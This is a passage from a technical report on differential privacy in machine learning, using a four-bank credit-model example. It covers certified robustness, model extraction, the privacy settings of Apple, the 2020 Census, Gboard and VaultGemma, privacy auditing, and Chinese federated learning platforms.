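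A dishonest bank can skip both steps. The server could clip each bank's whole update, but the dishonest bank would still have up to a quarter of the influence. Adding enough central noise to hide a bank's entire contribution is impractical, because with a large model and only four clients, the noise would drown out what the honest banks had learned.

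## Adversarial inputs and stolen models

Differential privacy can help a bank protect its loan-scoring model against an applicant who splits a debt or rounds an income figure to get a loan, and against a competitor who copies the model by querying it. Neither of them accesses or changes the training data, so the bank has to add the noise somewhere other than the training data.

### Noise in training and noise in the input

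Differentially private gradient descent adds noise only during training, after which the model's parameters are fixed. The model may still refuse one loan application and approve another that differs by a single yuan, because the privacy guarantee limits the effect of changes to the training data, not to an application.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to a model's input. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The model adds fresh noise each time it makes a prediction. If its output satisfies differential privacy for small changes to the pixels, an attacker who makes such changes can shift the probability of each answer only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this is separate from private training, and it gives no guarantee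 to the people whose data trained the model.

### The PixelDP certificate

A PixelDP model gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores over many runs with fresh noise. Let p₁ be the average score of the preferred answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The definition of differential privacy implies that a permitted change to the input cannot push p₁ below (p₁ − δ)/e^ε or raise p₂ above e^ε·p₂ + δ. The preferred answer therefore stays ahead if

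p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Lecuyer and colleagues mostly set epsilon to 1 and delta to 0.05. With those settings, if the only possible answers are "refuse" and "approve", the average score for refusal must be above about 0.90. Xie and colleagues later used much the same reasoning for malicious clients.

L is the maximum size of the permitted change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1. An L of 0.1 lets an attacker change one pixel by 10% of the scale or 100 pixels by 1% each. The noise must grow in proportion to L, and with these settings an L of 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

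On ImageNet photos, the noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3% for an L of 0.1 and to 37.7% for an L of 1. With the weaker noise, the model's answer was both correct and certified against any change shorter than 0.09 for 59% of the photos. Certifying an answer typically took 300 runs, which made a prediction 42 times slower.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee for nearly the same procedure. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every number in each copy, and takes the model's most common answer. If p_A is the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up, no change shorter than

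R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it.

Suppose a bank measures income and debt in units of 10,000 yuan and adds noise with a σ of 0.5, or 5,000 yuan. The model refuses 99% of the noisy copies of an application and approves 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16, or 11,600 yuan. If the applicant overstates income by 8,000 yuan and understates debt by 8,000 yuan, the change has a length of about 11,300 yuan, which is less than R, so the bank will still refuse. With the same noise and refusal rate, the PixelDP condition certifies a length of only about 0.28, or 2,800 yuan.

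The proof uses the same comparison of two bell curves as the privacy measure μ, but not the definition of differential privacy. A change of length r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the model's answers switch at a flat boundary perpendicular to that change. The share of refusals then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and refusals remain the majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a greater length from these probabilities alone, because the model could have such a boundary.

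The next table shows their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photos that the model classified correctly with a certificate of at least the given length.

| Length of change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 is still small for a photo. An attacker could, for example, change 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness scale each.

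The certificates take a lot of computation because the defender has to estimate p_A from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per photo, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the model then gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can also create inputs for which the model gives no answer.

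For a credit model, the bigger problem is deciding what counts as a small change. Splitting one debt into two raises the number of open loans by one, which may be a large change in the model's units even though the applicant owes the same amount. Adding more noise to the loan count would cover this change, but would also hide real differences between applicants. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that certify different amounts of change in different directions, which would let a bank treat income and the number of loans differently. It also mentions a series of negative results about the method.

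CAICT's 2020 framework recommends smoothing, citing Cohen and colleagues, but does not connect it with differential privacy. Wei and colleagues list smoothing under "model randomisation" (模型随机化), one of their ways to make algorithms more robust, and put differential privacy under privacy computing. This division is sensible because the two kinds of noise protect different things. Their explanation of why smoothing works, that randomness denies attackers the accurate information they need to improve an attack, is weaker because attackers can average over the randomness. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their own defence, they averaged the gradients from 20 noisy runs at each step. The certificate is more valuable because it holds even against an attacker who knows the model and the amount of noise.

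A guarantee against backdoors has to cover both the training data and the later input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides such guarantees. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 include models trained with differentially private gradient descent. According to the paper, provable robustness may reduce accuracy or require more computation.

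### Whether private training makes a model harder to fool

Early tests suggested that training a model with differential privacy, without adding noise at prediction time, makes it less resistant to adversarial examples. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same network on MNIST digits with and without differential privacy. The private version had an epsilon below 5 and recognised 96.5% of unaltered digits, against 99.1% for the ordinary one. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 10% of the brightness scale, accuracy fell to 61% for the private model and 80% for the ordinary one. The private model also did worse on digits with artificial fog, which was not designed to fool it, scoring 27% against the ordinary model's 92%.

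A simple linear model shows how training noise can help an attacker. Suppose the noise makes the weight for each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit too high or too low by 0.01. An attacker adds 0.1 to each pixel whose weight is too high and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others. The error in each weight then adds 0.001 to the score, for a total of 0.784. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.03.

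Xu and Chen (2026) proved in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that training noise makes small neural networks learn random patterns unrelated to the right answer. These patterns add an error under attack proportional to √T · d · σₙ, where T is the number of training steps, d the size of the input and σₙ the standard deviation of the noise.

In an apparent exception, Tursynbek and colleagues also found that private models with a very high clipping bound C, and therefore a lot of noise, seemed to withstand strong attacks better. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) concluded that this was probably an illusion. In some of the private models it tested, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so attacks that follow gradients got stuck, but the models were still easy to fool by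 other means.

To show this, they used an attack that needs only the model's answers. The attack starts from an input the model already gets wrong and gradually moves that input towards the original. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with changes of length 1 and 2 on two networks trained on MNIST. The first is a version of LeNet, a classic design for reading digits, and the second is a custom design.

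| Training | LeNet, length 1 | LeNet, length 2 | Custom, length 1 | Custom, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 28% | 79% | 19% | 83% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 39% | 76% | 22% | 71% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57% | 89% | 87% | 99.9% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 100% |

The second and third rows have the same epsilon. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where C is the clipping bound, so raising the bound adds noise without improving privacy. With a bound of 1, the private models were somewhat easier to fool than ordinary ones with small changes to the input and somewhat harder to fool with larger changes. With a bound of 10, they were much easier to fool. A bank that needs a certain epsilon can therefore avoid much of the damage by choosing a low bound.

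This helps to explain why *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its theory concerns linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the networks in these tests. Private training need not make a model fragile, but a low clipping bound does not guarantee robustness, since Tursynbek and colleagues used a bound of 1 for their main comparison.

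Training first on public data and then privately on sensitive data often improves accuracy, but Xu and Chen found that the benefit shrinks as the two datasets become less alike. They also cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues reporting that privately trained models need a specialised form of randomised smoothing to regain certified robustness. A bank that wants both privacy and certified robustness therefore cannot just add ordinary smoothing to a private model.

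Adversarial training, the 2021 white paper's own remedy, is also hard to combine with differential privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that training on several altered versions of each record greatly increases the time and memory required and complicates the privacy accounting. Adversarial training can also make a model depend more on individual records. The paper cites tests of six common defences against adversarial examples, all of which made membership inference easier. An organisation that follows the white paper's advice on both stability and privacy should therefore measure membership inference again after adversarial training. (The same paper cites a rise from 19% to 95% in Boenisch and colleagues' work as an increase in membership inference, but those figures are for the attack on the model's answers described above.)

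### A full copy for every client

In horizontal federated learning, the server sends the complete model to the clients in each round. Any of the four banks, or an intruder at one of them, can steal the model by keeping the last version, without needing to query it. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it hides only the updates. In vertical federated learning, a bank and an online shop can each keep the part of the model that handles their own data, so neither has to hold a full copy.

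A copy also makes it easier to find adversarial examples. A dishonest employee can use a laptop to test thousands of versions of an application and submit only the one that works. The query limits that Wei and colleagues recommend would not help, since the bank would receive a single, ordinary-looking application.

Changing the model later may not help much either, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools similar ones. Boenisch and colleagues found that such examples transferred better from ordinary models to private ones than from private models to ordinary ones. If the banks replaced a leaked ordinary model with a private one, an attacker could still use the leaked copy to make adversarial examples against the new model.

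The owner creates the kind of watermark that Wei and colleagues recommend by adding a hidden mark to a few training examples and giving them all a chosen label. If a suspect model gives marked inputs that label, it is probably a copy. The watermark is in effect a harmless backdoor, so methods that remove backdoors might also remove it. In federated learning, all clients receive the same model, so a shared watermark can show that a copy came from the group but not which bank leaked it.

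### Why private training does not stop extraction

An outsider without a copy of the model can still extract it through queries. Three queries are enough for the toy credit model if the service returns exact scores. The score for an application with no missed payments and no open loans equals the bias. The outsider can then submit one application with only a single missed payment and another with only a single open loan, and subtract the bias from each score to get the two weights.

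Private training might change the weights from 0.24 and 0.16 to 0.26 and 0.13. The same three queries would then give the attacker exactly 0.26 and 0.13, because the noise added during training is now part of the weights.

*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) reports a test of differential privacy as a defence against model extraction, using models that provide explanations for their decisions. Applying differential privacy to the training data had no significant effect on the models' decision boundaries and did not reduce extraction. Adding enough noise to the explanations could prevent extraction, but it made the explanations less useful to legitimate users faster than it hindered attackers.

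### Noise designed against extraction

Zheng and colleagues in Hong Kong designed a different kind of output noise in 2019, the boundary differentially private layer. It is for models with two possible answers. Many extraction attacks work by finding the decision boundary, the line between applications that the model approves and those it refuses. The layer leaves answers far from the boundary alone and randomly reverses some of those close to it. According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the probability of a reversal is

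1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

This epsilon applies to answers near the boundary and does not protect borrowers in the training data. At an epsilon of 1, the layer reverses about 16% of the answers in the boundary zone. At 0.01, the value used in one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it reverses almost half. An attacker who submits two applications from the zone then has barely more than a 50% chance of correctly determining whether both are on the same side of the boundary.

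The layer slows extraction but does not reliably stop it. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) calls the layer's effect very significant, but notes that in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments the extraction rate could still approach 90% after many queries.

Repeated queries are an obvious weakness. With an epsilon of 0.01, the correct answer is still slightly more common than the wrong one, so an attacker who submits the same application 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. The service can prevent this by caching, or storing its first answer and repeating it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, says that Yan and colleagues broke the layer with an attack that floods the service with queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized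 Deep Learning* (2023) says only that the layer cannot withstand this attack without caching. Even with caching, an attacker might get fresh answers by changing each application by a yuan.

This protection makes answers near the decision boundary less reliable for honest customers. A loan applicant near the threshold would get a nearly random decision, which a lender could hardly justify to the applicant or a regulator. The layer is better suited to services where a few wrong answers near the boundary do little harm. In a federated system, it would protect only against outside customers, because the clients hold the model and can run it without the layer.

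## Privacy settings, accuracy and errors in deployed systems

In their 2021 white paper, CAICT and JD's institute cite Apple and the US Census as examples of differential privacy to follow. Both used it to gather statistics about people, not to train models. The four banks would still face the same decisions as Apple and the Census about how much noise to add, whose data each guarantee should cover and how often to use the same person's data.

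### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that its devices would add noise to certain data before sending it to the company, which would use the data to learn, for example, which emoji were popular. It did not publish its epsilon. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by taking the Mac software apart, changing its settings files and watching how the program's behaviour changed (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

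Each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, and each kind of data had a daily allowance.

| Data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links did not yet work on Macs, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. On an iPhone with iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day, the maximum was 14.

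The allowance renewed every day, and unused amounts carried over. If somebody typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages, the device would send ten that day and ten the next. Over a year, the total epsilon for the four kinds of data could reach 5,840, which is too high to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

That total matters only if someone can link a year of reports to one device. Apple sends no user or device identifier with the reports, but Tang and colleagues did not determine how much this helps. If it helps, the long-term protection comes from Apple's handling of the reports, not from the noise. The reports also showed which features and languages a person used.

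Apple later published its settings for iOS 11. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an epsilon of 4 per contribution for word suggestions, emoji, search hints and two Safari features, and 2 for the types of health data that people edit. Each feature is limited to one or two contributions a day. If these limits apply separately, the total epsilon for the six features is 38 a day. Part of the apparent increase since 2017 may be a difference in counting, because a report file that Tang and colleagues reproduce already listed an epsilon of 4 for new words, while the settings file listed 2. But they also found that a test version of iOS 11 had raised the daily epsilon limit by at least 29.

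Devices report false values less often when epsilon is higher. Under the formula in Apple's overview, a device flips each bit of its report with a probability of 27% at an epsilon of 1, but only 1.8% at an epsilon of 4.

In an April 2025 post, Apple described newer uses of differential privacy in its AI features. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a certain phrase, and some of them answer at random. Apple sets the noise so that a phrase becomes visible only if hundreds of people use it. For email summaries, Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical descriptions of them to devices. Each device reports, with noise, which one is closest to its owner's recent mail. Apple then uses the most popular artificial emails to test and train its models. The post explains the method in detail but gives no epsilon.

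### The 2020 Census

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes counts for very small areas. The Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) puts the average occupied block at about 49 people and explains that exact counts for such blocks had made it possible to reconstruct individual records from earlier censuses. For 2020, the Bureau therefore added noise to the data that states use to draw voting districts.

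The US Census Bureau raised its epsilon steeply while preparing for the 2020 census. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the Bureau first tested an epsilon of 0.25 in early 2019 and told users that the results were too noisy to be useful. Later that year, it tried 4 for data on people and 2 for data on housing, and users reported substantial errors for small places and small groups. The final values were 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, or 19.61 in total, with a delta of 1 in 10 billion.

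The Bureau raised epsilon to meet an accuracy target. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* explains that in any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the count at least 95% of the time. Smaller areas had no such target. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes the worst case, a block with only one home, and adds that the errors largely cancel out in larger areas.

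Some errors came from corrections that the Bureau made after adding the noise. If a block has no residents from a certain group, and the noise is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability, the average count should be 0. But the Bureau could not publish negative counts, so it would raise −2 to 0, making the average published count 0.67. It also published exact state populations, so it had to subtract the extra people elsewhere. The National Academies found that these corrections made small populations look somewhat too large and some larger ones too small. The exact figures, which also included the number of housing units in every block, added to the risk of disclosure. The National Academies concluded that differential privacy might well be the best approach, but that the case for it "has not been made".

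Alabama had already sued to stop the new method. The lawsuit was unsuccessful, and states drew their districts with the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). But on June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned added noise in new statistical products. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data.

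The Bureau may now protect privacy only by publishing less detail, for example by grouping ages into ranges, or by withholding figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift and says the ban also covers swapped records and synthetic data. The 2020 data will not change, and the Bureau plans to show a sample of its new approach for the 2030 Census in mid-2027. Bureau leaders confirmed at a public session that the ban covers "formally private methods", the category that includes differential privacy, according to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026).

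Even when tables are less detailed, people can still uncover personal information by subtracting one exact table from another. If one table shows 12 residents over 80 in a town, and another shows 11 for the town without one street, then one resident over 80 lives on that street. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 Census standards, which the Bureau had shown to be insufficient by simulating attacks. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects most map-makers to find the coarser data unusable. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

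The American example that the white paper recommended has therefore ended, at least for now. The ban shows that a privacy method can lose political support when its errors fall on small towns and minority groups. It does not apply to AI training, and it is not evidence that the mathematics failed.

### Gboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is closer to what the white paper recommends because it combines differential privacy with federated learning. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google used the DP-FTRL algorithm to train more than twenty language models that it released for the keyboard. By then, every neural network that predicted the next word in Gboard had a privacy guarantee, and Google had decided to require one for all future neural language models in the app.

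Xu and colleagues state the guarantees in a different unit, ρ (rho), which suits Gaussian noise. A standard formula converts it to an epsilon for any chosen delta:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The models had a ρ between 0.2 and 2. With the same delta as the census, 1 in 10 billion, this corresponds to an epsilon between about 4.5 and 15.6. The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes to one model. If a phone contributes to two models with a ρ of 1 each, its total ρ is 2, and its epsilon rises from 10.6 to 15.6.

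Xu and colleagues describe the models as highly useful despite the noise. Google first trained them on public data, so they had less to learn from the private training, and it could average updates from very many phones. But only two of the models also used secure aggregation. For the others, the guarantee protects phone owners from people who study the finished model, but not from an intruder on Google's server. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected trusted execution environments to play a larger part as Google added generative AI.

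### VaultGemma

Google could keep VaultGemma's noise tolerable at an epsilon of 2 per sequence only by using very large batches. According to *VaultGemma*, each training step averaged the clipped gradients of about 518,000 sequences. For each parameter, the noise in the sum had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping bound, or about a millionth of the bound after averaging. Over a billion parameters, that makes a noise vector about 4% as long as the bound. With the same noise and a batch of 600, the size that Abadi and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the noise vector would have been 32 times as long as the bound and would have obscured the gradient.

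Google used 2,048 of its AI chips and shortened the sequences to make such large batches feasible. The four banks had only a few thousand borrowers each, too few for batches of that size regardless of hardware.

The model copied none of the training text in Google's memorisation test, but the protection against copying lowered its quality. It scored 52% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 71% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 51% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. It was better than GPT-2 at recalling facts but worse at choosing sensible continuations.

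It also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 in open-ended writing, according to FactScore results in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). FactScore measures the share of claims in a model's answers that a reference source supports.

| Topics | Gemma 3 | VaultGemma | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 52% | 43% | 28% |
| Science | 50% | 40% | 39% |

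Gemma 3's newer training recipe again accounts for part of the gap. At its release in 2025, Google's VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Researchers were still testing it as an example of such a model in September 2026.

### Comparing the guarantees

| System | Guarantee | Protected unit | How losses build up | Who adds the noise |
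|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, macOS 10.12 | ε = 1 or 2 | One item | New allowance every day | The user's device |
| Apple, iOS 11 | ε = 2 or 4 | One contribution | One or two a day per feature | The user's device |
| 2020 Census, voting district data | ε = 17.14 for people, 2.47 for housing; δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | One person or housing unit | Fixed for these tables; later tables add to it | The Census Bureau |
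| Gboard | ε of about 4.5 to 15.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | One phone's contribution to a model | Each further model adds to it | Google's server |
| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2; δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Fixed; repeated text counts separately | Google's training program |

The census and Apple offer about equally strong protection against an attacker who makes false accusations 1% of the time. Such an attacker could correctly identify at most about half of the people in the census data, and the limit is 55% for a single contribution to Apple with an epsilon of 4. The census has the highest epsilon of these systems, 17.14, which makes it look the weakest, though some Gboard models come close. But the census noise followed a bell curve, so its epsilon describes an extreme case that almost never occurs, whereas Apple's random bit-flipping can cause the full privacy loss every time. The census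 guarantee also covers a person's whole record in the tables, while Apple's covers one emoji or word.

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers a single sequence, so if a person's blog fills ten sequences, the epsilon for the whole blog can be as high as 20, which is a much weaker guarantee. Apple's guarantee has the advantage of holding against Apple itself, which epsilon doesn't reflect, whereas the Census Bureau and Google handle the data or updates before adding noise.

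### When the code does not match the proof

All these figures depend on the software doing what the proof describes. In private training, a common mismatch is in how the program picks records for each batch. The usual calculation assumes that each record has an independent chance of being included, but many programs shuffle the records and go through them in order, which is faster and keeps all batches the same size.

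Suppose Bank A's program shuffles its records and divides them into 100 batches. It uses Ms Li's record exactly once in each pass. If it instead samples each record independently with a probability of 1% at each step, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't use her record at all in 100 steps. This uncertainty protects her. If the noise were negligible, an attacker could detect her record in every shuffled pass but in only 63% of the randomly sampled ones.

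Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the difference can be substantial and warned against reporting an epsilon for random sampling after training on shuffled data. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then attacked models trained on shuffled data and measured privacy losses up to four times the stated ones, though the gap was much smaller in some settings.

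Google's team avoided this mistake when training VaultGemma. It sampled sequences at random, then padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size, and used a privacy calculation made for this method. Padding took up less than 2% of the batches.

Noise generators can also fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a generator can produce only multiples of 0.3, a true count of 10 might be published as 10.3 or 10.6, while a true count of 11 might be published as 10.4 or 10.7, but never 10.3. Anyone who sees 10.3 therefore knows that the count is 10 rather than 11, whatever the epsilon. Real gaps are far smaller, but an attacker can see them in the last digits.

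In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy*, Ilya Mironov (2012) found this flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available. Programmers can avoid it by rounding the results coarsely or by drawing noise in whole numbers, as the Census Bureau did.

### Auditing a guarantee

Auditing with canaries, which are conspicuous test records, can expose such errors. In the most direct kind of audit, the auditor trains many models with one canary and many without it, then tries to tell the two groups apart. If the auditor succeeds more often than the stated epsilon and delta allow, the privacy guarantee is false.

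In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the published code for a new training method with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and delta of 1 in 100,000. They trained 100,000 small models on handwritten digits with a chosen test record and 100,000 without it. Their attack detected the record in 4.92% of the models trained on it and wrongly reported it in 0.17% of the others. At that false-positive rate, the claimed guarantee allows a true-positive rate of only about 0.22%. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the real epsilon had to be at least 2.79. The code contained a bug that the proof on paper could not have revealed.

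Nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that trains one model and uses many test records at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model and then guesses which records were included. If delta is negligible, an epsilon of 1 means the auditor can be right at most about 73% of the time on average, since e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. If the auditor guesses 800 out of 1,000 correctly, epsilon must be at least about ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, minus an allowance for luck.

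Audits can prove that a guarantee is broken but not that it holds, because the canaries may be too weak, as the older kinds were in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues. Google's memorisation test for VaultGemma did not estimate epsilon, so it was not an audit in this sense.

### What a buyer should check

Differential privacy limits an attacker's success, but the limit can be loose, and it does not guarantee that every person in a database is safe from re-identification. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises customers that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database if they use its software. Near and colleagues published the final version of NIST's guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 to help buyers judge such claims.

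Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy* notes that the guidelines arrange the things to check in a pyramid. Epsilon and the protected unit are at the top, the algorithm and its implementation are below them, and factors such as security and data collection are at the bottom. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small epsilon gives little protection if the noise generator is faulty or an intruder can copy the original records.

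If a vendor offers the four banks training software with "an epsilon of 1", the banks should check whether this covers a single loan or everything a borrower has contributed. If they retrain the model every month on the same borrowers, simple addition gives a total epsilon of up to 60 after a year. A more careful calculation may give a lower total, but the vendor should be able to show that calculation, along with the delta.

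The banks should also ask whether the program samples records as the calculation assumes, how it generates noise, and who can see gradients or updates before it adds the noise. They should ask for the results of an audit that used strong test records on the version they will run. They also need access to the source code. Tang and colleagues could recover Apple's settings from the finished software, but found it hard to confirm that the algorithms were correct.

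## Chinese federated learning platforms in use

Chinese companies have mostly sold federated learning to institutions that want to build a model together without handing over their records, such as a bank and a data company. Google, by contrast, used it to train keyboard models on very large numbers of phones. The Chinese projects often use vertical federated learning, in which the partners hold different information about the same people, and they have relied mainly on encryption to protect that information.

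### The platforms

WeBank released its FATE software in February 2019 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to FATE's *An Industrial Grade Federated Learning Framework*. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FATE*, describe it as an industrial-grade project for enterprises and institutions. This is partly a company claim, since three of the five authors worked at WeBank, but *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), by outside researchers, similarly calls FATE production-ready software for large organisations. It also finds that FATE offers no specific help with converting partners' data to a common format.

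By late 2020, ByteDance and JD's technology business also had commercial platforms. Wei and colleagues reported pilot projects in insurance pricing, lending, online advertising and city management. Tencent sold a federated learning product under its T-Sec security brand. RealAI's RealSecure spared developers from writing separate code for each participant. The 2020 framework also states that RealAI had helped several institutions solve their data security and privacy problems, but RealAI helped write the framework, so this is effectively the company's own claim.

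Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, put more emphasis on secure multi-party computation. Its Morse platform served lenders and joint marketing campaigns. In 2022, Ant released SecretFlow, open-source software that supports both multi-party computation and federated learning. *CryptDough* (2026), a paper on secure data analysis, cites SecretFlow's computing engine, SecretFlow-SPU.

China Unicom's white paper on AI privacy protection (2023) distinguishes federated learning, in which partners train on their own raw data and exchange intermediate results, from multi-party computation, in which they encrypt the data itself and compute on that. The white paper reports that platforms based on such techniques were in use in government, finance and healthcare, and that companies were still exploring uses in energy and industry. It describes the aim with a common Chinese slogan, that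 data should be "usable but not visible".

### Matching the customers

Suppose Bank A has 100,000 borrowers and wants to improve its credit model using a data company's records of how often each of a million people returns online orders. The two have 80,000 customers in common and must identify them before they can train the model.

They use private set intersection, a protocol that finds the entries two lists share. In a common version, each partner turns its customers' phone numbers into codes and raises each code to a secret power. The partners then swap lists and apply their own secret power to the other's list. The order makes no difference:

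(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

A phone number on both lists produces the same final value, and neither partner can recover the numbers that are only on the other's list.

This step hides each partner's other customers but shows both partners which 80,000 they share. The data company learns that these people borrow from Bank A. If the bank had entered only customers in debt restructuring, the company would also learn that they are in financial trouble. *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) says this leak keeps many privacy-sensitive organisations from adopting vertical federated learning. It proposes training on everyone known to either partner, with artificial data in place of missing records, so that neither learns who is shared. In the example, training would cover 1,020,000 people instead of 80,000, though the data company could reduce this number by using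 only a sample of its customers.

The matching protocol also does not check that entries are genuine. A dishonest data company could add the phone numbers of people who have never been its customers, such as a rival's employees, and learn which of them borrow from the bank.

### Training on encrypted values

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, describe how two partners train logistic regression, a simple model often used for credit scoring. They use additively homomorphic encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If E(u) is the encrypted form of u, then

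E(u) + E(v) = E(u + v)

v × E(u) = E(v × u)

A coordinator creates the keys. Both partners can encrypt, but only the coordinator can decrypt.

In a simplified example using the toy credit model, the bank's part of the score is 0.4 for a customer who defaulted. The customer returned two orders, and the data company's parameter for returns is 0.05, so its part is 0.1. The bank subtracts the outcome, 1, from its part and sends E(−0.6) to the data company. The data company adds 0.1 to get the encrypted error, E(−0.5), then multiplies this by 2, the number of returned orders, to get E(−1). It adds up the results for a batch of customers and sends the encrypted total to the coordinator, which decrypts it and sends it back. The company uses this total to adjust its parameter, and the bank adjusts its own parameters in the same way.

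The encryption hides the bank's outcomes while the company calculates, but the decrypted total can still reveal them. If the batch contained only this customer, the company would receive −1, divide it by the two returned orders and get an error of −0.5. It could tell from the negative sign that the customer defaulted. Larger batches mix customers together, but the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) lists attacks that recover the outcomes, called labels, from batch gradients too.

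Labels can leak even more easily from neural networks if the bank returns a separate, unencrypted gradient for each customer. Suppose 5% of borrowers default and an untrained model predicts a risk of 0.05 for everyone. The error is 0.95 for a defaulter and 0.05 for anyone else, so defaulters tend to have much longer gradients, which the data company can use to infer who defaulted. According to the survey, this attack can work even when the bank passes the data company's results through its own trainable layers.

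Researchers are still finding ways to infer labels. *LEA* (2026) presents an attack that, by its own comparison, covers more settings than earlier methods and does not require the attacker to know how common each label is. However, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) argues that existing attacks are fragile because they depend on the features and labels being aligned.

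### Training decision trees

Many lenders prefer decision trees, which sort customers by a series of questions. SecureBoost builds these trees in vertical federated learning, and it doesn't need a separate coordinator because the bank holds the decryption key.

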